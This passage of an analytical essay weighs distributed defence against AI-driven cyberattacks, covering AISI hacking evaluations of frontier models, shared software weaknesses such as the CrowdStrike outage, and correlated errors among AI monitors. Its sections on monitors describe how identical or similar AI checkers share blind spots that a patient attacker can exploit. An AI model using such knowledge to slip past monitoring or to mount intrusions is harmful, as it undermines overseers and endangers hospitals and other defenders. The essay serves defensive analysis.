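Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure and on the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in energy per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear leap in destruction per dollar, though the evidence on that measure is weak. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time assuming exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a fitted curve that steepens faster. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the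 height of a building (13 of 16 trends), and rarer in measures close to what people wanted from the product (two of six). A score on a hacking test is more like a building's height than like the harm an attacker wants to do, so jumps in such scores should be more common than jumps in damage.

Some jumps also began a period of faster progress. In 1987 a new material put the record temperature for superconductors 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. If attacker capability followed this pattern, defenders who survived the first jump would have less time before the next rise.

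AI Impacts compared each advance with the past rate of progress. The objection to distributed defence depends instead on how large an advance is relative to the differences between defenders, and the two comparisons can give different results. A century of progress in a slow-moving field may be too little to defeat any more defenders, while a year of ordinary progress in a fast-moving field may be enough to defeat almost all of them.

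### How steady progress can look sudden

Many attacks are long chains of steps, and one failure can end the attempt. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, each with the same chance of success, and the attacker cannot retry. At 90% per step, the attack works about 3% of the time. At 95% it works 19% of the time, and at 98% it works 52% of the time. If 1,000 hospitals each face this attack, an improvement from 90% to 98% per step raises the expected number of breaches from 34 to 524.

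Progress on the individual steps of an attack would have looked steady, while the number of successful break-ins would have jumped. Patients are affected by the break-ins, so smooth improvement in the underlying AI does not refute the critics. Tracking the individual steps, however, could have given the hospitals warning.

Differences between defenders soften the effect. In the table, some networks take only 8 steps to defeat, some take 32 and some take 100.

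| Success per step | 8 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 0.003% | 15% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 0.6% | 29% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% | 13% | 50% |

If every network takes 32 steps, the improvement from 90% to 98% multiplies the losses by 15. If the networks are split evenly among the three groups, it multiplies them by just over three. As in the threshold model, the drawback of this variety is that the weakest third already has heavy losses before the attacker improves.

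Cheaper attempts can have the same effect as greater skill. If the attacker can retry each failed step once, a 90% chance of success per step becomes 99%, and the 32-step attack succeeds 72% of the time instead of 3%. A fall in the price of running an AI model could therefore look like a jump in capability to defenders, even if the model has not improved.

### Hacking tests in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's hacking ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and using weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight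 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. In a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0. Results from METR, a non-profit organisation that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, using METR's method and ten professional security experts, found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Buterin's second case would produce a shortening doubling time, but in so short a record, one change to a faster steady rate would look the same.

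Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then went well beyond both of AISI's trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. In July 2026 it described them as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

The exact size of these jumps is unknown because the test was almost too easy for the models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, although AISI limited how much text each model could process on a task. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate time horizons at all. The limit makes models comparable but understates the capability of the newest ones, which benefit most from processing more text, so the fitted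 trend depends partly on a choice AISI made for convenience.

In AISI's longer exercises, counting finished attacks can show a sharper jump in capability than counting steps. *The Last Ones* is a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's post of the same name, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, 38% more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

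If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 would finish the attack about one time in five. Opus 4.6 never finished, so a few steps were probably much harder than the rest, and getting past one of those can put the later steps within reach. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at *Cooling Tower*, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before. AISI noted that its estimate of the best available capability had risen considerably without the release of a new model.

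### A harder test in December 2026

Both exercises had weak defences and no defenders, so AISI spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its simulated company has stronger security controls, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

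OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. The newer model cut the cost by more than half, although the success rate had already reached 100%.

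This is the strongest evidence so far for a jump, because the success rate went from zero to 100% in one model generation and the test's builders did not expect it. A wrong forecast alone would be weak evidence, since steady progress can also surprise experts. But a test of this kind may exaggerate the jump. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed only at one hard step near the end, a small improvement that just got GPT-6 Astra past that step would produce the same result.

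AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, and nobody was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, without real users or the outdated systems that most organisations have accumulated. It also lacked some modern protections and recent updates. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error weakens the claim that AI can break into hardened networks more than it weakens the comparison between models. AISI plans to repeat the test with starting points both outside and inside the network.

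AISI thinks its results probably understate what the models can do, calling them "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It also sees no evidence yet that the acceleration will slow down. The first claim is plausible, because a model that succeeds every time has not shown its limit. The second is weak evidence about the future, since trends often slow without warning.

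### Whether the leader pulled away

Rival companies made these large gains at about the same time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026, and according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind. In July AISI found that the best of them for hacking, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for other open-weight models in its internal evaluations.

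The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every eight months, the leader's horizon is 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as that of a model four to seven months behind. If they double every 4.7 months, it is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same.

So far this looks closer to Buterin's first two cases than to his third. That is reassuring for anyone who fears that one company's AI will take over, but much less so for a hospital, because a capability that spreads to every developer within months also spreads to attackers. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of the Astra models during 2027.

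The third case remains possible, partly because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that AISI's leaders warned the prime minister on 30 November 2026 that AI could considerably speed up its own development as early as 2027. They cited Anthropic's figures showing that Claude did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. They also called the conclusion conjecture. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and many of the statistics came from the developers.

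### How far the measures disagree

Mythos Preview looks less exceptional in software engineering than in hacking. According to AISI, METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months without the model and 4 months with it. This is weak evidence, because adding one model can change a fitted trend only by a limited amount, but it shows no sign of a break like the one in AISI's own hacking tests.

Both findings can be right, because a model can improve faster at one kind of work than at another, and a modest gain in general skill can produce a sudden rise in completed attacks, as in the 32-step example.

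Even among hacking tests, the measured size of the change varies. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports a finding by the security firm XBOW that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement, but it sounds much less dramatic than finishing an attack that no model had finished before. GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra had all successes, but in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59% between the two models.

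### Size against the spread of defenders

Irregular's other results are more relevant to the objection because they cover targets of different difficulty. The company sorts its FrontierCyber challenges, which use real software and hardware, into four levels.

| Level of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

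If each level stood for a quarter of all defenders, the share that the attacker defeats would rise from about 12% to 33%. Its success rate would jump against defenders at the easy level but would not change noticeably against those at the elite level. Challenges are only a rough substitute for defenders, and Irregular's labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for AI, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Still, the advance that took the attacker from never defeating Zero Energy to always defeating it would let it defeat only about another fifth of such a varied group.

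This section has no comparable figures for real organisations. Haigh gave his NCSC response to the Zero Energy results a strong title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

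Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks the newest models may well be able to break into some British company networks without human help. He did not estimate what share of networks they could break into, which is p(C) in the threshold model. If the Astra models raised this share from 2% to 5%, the rise was modest for British companies, and the firms that repair hacked networks could probably cope. If they raised it from 2% to 60%, they were a capability jump, even if every doubling arrived on schedule.

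## Weaknesses that different defenders share

A hospital, a health agency and a software firm can have different owners, budgets and staff but run the same operating system, buy security software from the same company and ask the same AI model whether a message looks suspicious. How much a sudden jump in attacker capability harms distributed defence depends on how much the defenders share, which is often more than their owners realise.

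### The monoculture argument

In farming, a monoculture is a single crop variety grown everywhere, so one disease can ruin the whole harvest. Daniel Geer and six other security specialists applied the idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003). Microsoft's systems then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and several worms had recently spread among them. The group argued that a single flaw could expose nearly every machine at once. They added that Microsoft's tight integration of its products made them more complex, and so more likely to contain flaws, and made it hard for customers to leave. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

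The paper was controversial. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases. Geer lost his job at the security firm @stake, whose clients included Microsoft, just as the paper came out.

Marcus Ranum, another security specialist, replied that two computers with the same operating system are not as alike as two cloned potatoes. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, accepted much of this in his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*. Machines with the same system have different settings, firewalls and patches, and he thought this was one reason the Storm worm infected at most about 10 million of its billion or more possible victims. He also thought the 2003 argument had understated the cost of diversity, because every extra system needs its own experts, and one system locked down by experts is safer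 than two run by less skilled staff. He added that two or three systems provide very little diversity compared with hundreds of varieties of potato, and that a network with several systems is open to attacks on any of them.

The last point is right about a single network. If a hospital runs half its computers on Windows and half on Linux, an intruder has two possible ways in, either of which may lead to the patient records. But if half the hospitals in a region run Windows and half run Linux, a flaw in one system exposes only half of them. Geer's paper was mainly about society as a whole, while Schneier's later objections mostly concern one organisation's network, so both can be correct.

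A limit of 50% would still be too loose for hospitals. The region with ten hospitals that each run at 85% of capacity can cope with one closure but not two. If half of its hospitals use one operating system and half use another, a flaw in either system closes five hospitals, and the other five would need to run at 170% of capacity. To keep the damage to one closure, every hospital would need a different system. Few hospital managers could find ten good systems, and the region's technicians would have to know all of them.

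### Old bugs in four operating systems

Defenders who buy from different makers may still share a weakness. In September 2026, researchers at Graz University of Technology published one that affects Windows, Linux, Android and macOS. Each system has a service that tells programs when a file changes, so that a PDF viewer, for example, can refresh a document. Someone with an ordinary account on a computer can use this service to follow what another user is doing without opening any of that user's files. *'Decades-old' bugs found affecting Windows, Android, macOS and Linux* (Fadilpašić, 2026) dates the weakness to 2000 in Windows, 2005 in Linux, 2007 in macOS and 2008 in Android.

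The leak was much worse on some systems than on others. Help Net Security's *Other users can watch your browsing and time your keystrokes* (2026) reports that on Windows the researchers' second account detected 95.7% of another user's visits to popular websites in Firefox, but only 32% in Edge. On Linux they could record when a user pressed each key, but not which key. macOS leaked the least of the three desktop systems, partly because its service reports only on files the watching account is allowed to read.

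The makers did not treat the matter as urgent. The researchers reported their findings to all four security teams between August and October 2025, and all four acknowledged them. Microsoft answered that the behaviour was by design and that it revealed only the names and locations of files. Windows has an optional setting that mitigates the problem, but it is off by default. Linux developers released a partial fix that winter. Digital Trends' *File-notification systems can expose your activity across popular operating systems* reports that Android and macOS have no patch, and describes the risk as low for most people because an attacker already needs access to the device.

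That judgement is fair for a laptop with one user, but less convincing for a hospital workstation shared by dozens of staff, where a file's name can reveal a patient's diagnosis. The researchers also pointed out that names and locations were enough to rebuild a browsing history. But the bugs are weak evidence that an attacker could defeat many defenders at once, because they would not let an outsider shut down even one hospital. They are better evidence that separately built systems can contain the same mistake for about 20 years.

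Android is built on the Linux kernel, so the four systems are not as unrelated as Digital Trends describes them. Windows and macOS have their own code and seem to share only a design idea: a program allowed to watch a folder may be notified of whatever happens inside it. Experiments have similarly found that programmers who work independently make some of the same mistakes. Sébastien Huneault, working separately from the Graz researchers, had reported similar behaviour in Windows to Microsoft in April 2025. If honest researchers could find the problem twice independently, an attacker could have found it too.

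Processors from different makers can also share weaknesses. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* describes a flaw in how chips guess which instruction comes next to save time. Researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa saw the underlying behaviour in every brand they tested (Intel, AMD and Arm), but built a complete attack on Linux only for Intel chips. Again, the attacker must already be running a program on the machine, and Linux now has protections against the attack. Using the flaw against all three brands would take more work for AMD and Arm, and the owners of those machines might hear about the Intel attack in the meantime, so a shared weakness makes it possible, but not certain, that defenders will fail at the same time.

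### One supplier and 8.5 million machines

A clear case of many organisations failing together through a supplier was an accident. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches its customers' computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a routine update to the data that Falcon uses to recognise attacks. The update made Falcon check 21 values when the program had only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines.

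The crashes grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and emergency call centres in many countries. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest 500 American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with the largest losses in health care and banking. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it examined, about a third. The study detected them by checking which services had vanished from the internet, so some may have had other causes.

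Withdrawing the update did not fix the machines that had already crashed, because many could no longer start up properly and so could not receive a correction. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 25 July, six days after the update. The hospital services that Tully and colleagues followed mostly returned within hours. Delta Air Lines took much longer and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most other airlines recovered sooner. The same update hit all of them, so the difference came from how each had organised its systems and repairs.

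The 8.5 million machines in Microsoft's estimate were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Geer's limit of half the machines in an industry would probably never have applied to CrowdStrike. But its customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals, so the failure of a small share of computers had large consequences. A regulator who wanted to prevent a repeat would need to count how many hospitals in a region would close if one supplier failed, rather than how many computers run its product.

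It is harder to say whether an attack through a supplier would be worse. The faulty update left customers' data intact, and CrowdStrike immediately told everyone what had gone wrong. An attacker who controlled the same update system could have erased the data and kept quiet. But the attacker would first have to get into CrowdStrike, which is presumably much harder than getting into a typical hospital, and the accident provides no evidence about how hard it is. It does support distributed defence to some extent, since computers running macOS, Linux or a competitor's security program kept working.

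### AI models that make the same mistakes

Defenders increasingly use AI models to review code, screen messages and look for intruders. Those who use the same model share its blind spots, and using different models solves this only if those models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It used two public datasets, one with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models' answers to 14,042. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first dataset, compared with the 13% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. In the second dataset, the figure was 60%, compared with 33%.

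Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the group of 71, the results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

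Their measure shows whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but a defender cares more about how often both are wrong at the same time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes closer to this. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would have by chance, and divides the result by the largest possible excess over chance. Zero means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree completely.

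Suppose two models each decide whether a message is an attack, and each is wrong on 10% of messages. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of messages and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points above 82% out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of messages instead of 1%. In this simple case, with two equally accurate models and yes-or-no answers, the score equals the failure correlation.

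Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions accounted for little of this. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions, and models with an unusual architecture did not seem different enough to avoid it. The researchers consider the cause an open question.

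They also had nine AI models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family correct 71% of the time and a model from another company 67%, although the second model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). An AI system that checks another's work may therefore miss the errors it would have made itself.

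Rising similarity does not necessarily make defenders worse off, because the better models also make fewer errors. Suppose two weak monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.2. About 7% of attacks get past both. If two strong monitors each miss 5% and their failures have a correlation of 0.6, about 3% get past both. The strong pair is safer, but adding the second monitor cuts missed attacks by less than two fifths, compared with almost two thirds in the weak pair.

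A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues fits this pattern. Firms that used the latest models hired better applicants than firms that chose models at random, even though the latest models were more alike. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so part of the agreement was justified. But if 20 monitors picking out suspicious messages agreed as much as these firms did, about a fifth of the messages would pass all of them.

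Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier and measured mostly answers to multiple-choice questions, a very different task from recognising an intruder. It is unclear whether they overstate or understate the overlap among current models, since newer models may have grown even more alike, or developers may have trained them on more varied material. The average overlap figures also come from questions that were not chosen to expose the gaps that models share. A patient attacker can keep looking for a message that gets past several models, and then send it to everyone who uses them.

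### Identical monitors

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a "fleet" of AI agents that all run on one underlying model. They find that adding monitors to such a fleet cannot reduce its error rate below a "non-diversifiable detection floor". They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they describe the paper as preliminary and its numbers as illustrative.

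A simple example shows how such a floor can arise. Suppose each monitor gives every event a suspicion score, and an alarm sounds when the monitors' average score is above 3. Without errors, an attack would score 6 and harmless activity would score 0, but each monitor's score has an error with a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are all separate, they tend to cancel out as monitors are added. If the monitors run on the same model, they share part of the error, and averaging cannot remove that part. The table assumes that the shared part has a standard deviation of 3 and the separate part 4, which gives a total of 5 because the squares add (9 + 16 = 25).

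| Number of monitors | Attacks missed, errors all separate | Attacks missed, errors partly shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 3% | 18% |
| 100 | about 1 in a billion | 16% |
| Unlimited | none | 16% |

Although the correlation between two monitors' errors is only 0.36 here, the 90 monitors after the tenth reduce the share of missed attacks by just two percentage points. To do better, the owner must reduce the error that the monitors share. If the 100 monitors used four models instead of one, and the models' errors were independent of one another, the share of missed attacks would fall from 16% to about 3%. Goel and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the models' errors would be independent, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

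The floor therefore depends on the assumptions that every monitor inherits the same error and that the model's quality is fixed. A better model, or a person who checks a sample of events, would lower the floor.

Nagaraj and Lee make a stronger claim about harm that cannot be undone, such as a payment that nobody can recall. They conclude that monitoring or intervening while the agents are running cannot change the probability of eventual disaster, and that only measures taken in advance can. This requires much stronger assumptions, including that monitoring does not affect the rate of irreversible events and that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. Together, these two assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. The second fails if a bank holds large transfers for an hour until a person approves them, and monitoring can then prevent some of the harm. The result is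 more plausible for actions that take effect immediately.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that an intelligent attacker makes a shared model more dangerous, because the gain from defeating it grows with the number of firms that use it, while the cost of finding a way through may stay the same. If that cost is $1 million and each firm is worth $10,000 to the attacker, a model with 50 users isn't worth attacking, but a model with 1,000 users would bring in $10 million. However, a model with more customers also earns its developer more money to spend on security, which would raise the attacker's cost. Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that risk rises with the number of users holds only if the attacker's cost does not grow with that number.

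Shared errors are also hard to notice. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that when all the checkers fail in the same way, they appear to confirm each other. A manager who sees ten monitors approve a message cannot tell from their agreement alone whether the message is safe or they all missed the same thing. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign, and mixing in different kinds of check, such as human review and fixed rules. In a hospital, a rule that no outside message can change a drug dose would still work if every AI monitor were fooled.

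### The advantages of sharing

One good reason for defenders to share components is that a single fix serves every product containing the same code. Google's Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, for instance, are both built on a common base called Chromium, so nobody has to find and repair a flaw in that base twice. By contrast, the design mistake behind the file-notification bugs needed a separate repair in each operating system. A year after the researchers first reported it, one system had a partial fix, another had an optional one and two had none.

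Sharing also concentrates expertise. Suppose four groups of hospitals each use their own software, which fails in 5% of years, independently of the others. If the groups adopted one system and combined their security staff, they might cut the failure rate to 2%. Each hospital's software would fail less than half as often, but all four groups would fail together about once in 50 years instead of almost never. The common system would therefore protect virus samples better, but separate systems would be more likely to keep some hospitals open unless staff could repair the common one very quickly.

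CrowdStrike also had a reason to send updates quickly. It wanted to tell every customer about a new attack within minutes, but the same speed spread its faulty update to 8.5 million machines. After the accident, it promised to release such updates in stages. If it had first sent the faulty one to 1% of those machines and waited the same 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staged releases make most customers wait longer for protection, which matters most when an attack is already spreading. A sensible compromise might be to release routine updates slowly and emergency updates quickly, although staff are also most likely to make mistakes in an emergency.

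Individual defenders are badly placed to strike this balance. A hospital that buys the most popular system gets good support and staff who already know it, while most of the added risk of a regional shutdown falls on other people. If every hospital makes this sensible choice, the region can end up with one supplier. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that firms connected by contagion spend too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to others, and they see this as a case for regulation. Geer and his co-authors also called for government action in 2003. A limit on how many hospitals may depend on one supplier would be much milder than central control, since it would not decide who may use a dangerous capability, but defenders acting separately are unlikely to adopt one.

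## How much protection diversity has given

A cap on how many hospitals may depend on one supplier helps only if different suppliers' products rarely share a serious weakness. The case for distributed defence doesn't require products to fail independently, only that whatever defeats one design usually spares several others, so that the survivors can help the rest. Software engineers tested a version of this idea in the 1980s. Other evidence comes from counts of security flaws in operating systems and from a disease that struck American maize in 1970.

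### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently in 1 of every 1,000 cases, at least two of them fail together in about 3 of every million. Voting would then be more than 300 times as reliable as any one version.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, doubted that separately written versions of a program fail independently, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the same hard points. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, working from the same specification, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with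 each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that Knight and Leveson's statistics imply for independent programs. Eight programs failed together on two cases. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed on the same case about twice, but they did so 325 times.

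Using programmers from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults occurred in more than one program, and every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested only whether the angle at one of the points was 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

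Knight and Leveson wrote that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that a result from one small problem may not extend to others. They did not conclude that the method is useless. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

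No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million cases. Because the programs' failures were correlated, the group was much less reliable than it would have been with independent failures, but it was still more reliable than most of its members.

### Why separate work is not independent work

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Their explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version, written by a randomly chosen programmer, fails on input x. Two people who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that come up in use, which E denotes, this gives:

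P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var θ

This is the earlier formula for defenders who share only an attacker, except that the difficulty of the input replaces the attacker's capability. The variance term is again the amount by which the probability of joint failure exceeds its value under independence, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard and that 20% of all the versions anyone might write fail on it, while no version fails on the rest. A typical version then fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in 25 million. They actually fail together on one in 25,000, a thousand times as often, even if they were written separately.

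Voting can even increase the chance of failure on inputs that defeat most versions. If an input defeats 60% of versions, a majority vote among three fails on it 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee therefore worked out a condition that several versions must meet to be better than one.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes:

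P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would.

For example, suppose half the inputs involve angles and half involve distances. A version written with method A has a 1.8% chance of failing on an angle input and a 0.2% chance on a distance input, and for method B these chances are reversed. Each method fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two method A versions fail together on 164 inputs in a million, while a method A version and a method B version fail together on 36. If the two versions' failures were independent, they would fail together on 100.

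Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for physical equipment, where operating conditions vary rather than inputs. Two pumps of the same make may both fail on a hot day, but a pump prone to fail in heat and one prone to fail in cold will rarely fail together.

These results help in choosing what kind of diversity to buy. Hiring a second team to do the same job in the same way does not remove the variance term. A hospital gains more from a paper backup for its electronic records, because whatever makes a computer fail seldom affects paper.

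The same reasoning applies when one AI model writes code and another checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring how far the two share blind spots by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If the checker misses 30% of the first and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3, where 1 would mean independence. Ghanem argues that traditional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover, since they don't learn from examples as language models do. Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems that share a model fail together across writing, defending and testing software, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

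### AI agents repeat the experiment

N-version programming used to be mostly limited to safety-critical systems because of its cost. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), writing N versions cost around N times as much as writing one, but language models have cut that cost significantly. Cheap extra designs would strengthen the case for diversity, provided that the AI-written designs really differ.

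Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code. They tested 69 combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. That ratio of 3.7 is smaller than the tenfold ratio for Knight and Leveson's students, but the two are not strictly comparable because they depend on how often the individual programs fail.

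Varying the language and the agent did not remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues examined 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

Most of the failures came from one geometry calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. Every agent product except OpenAI's Codex produced at least one program that failed in some way.

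Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and had each group vote. Failures per million fell from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make voting look a little better than it was. One bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, while the average for groups would have stayed between 110 and 140. Voting protected very well against one unusually bad program, since no group failed more than 419 times. It protected much less against the mistake that many programs shared, because two programs with the same mistake outvote a correct one.

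### Flaws in eleven operating systems

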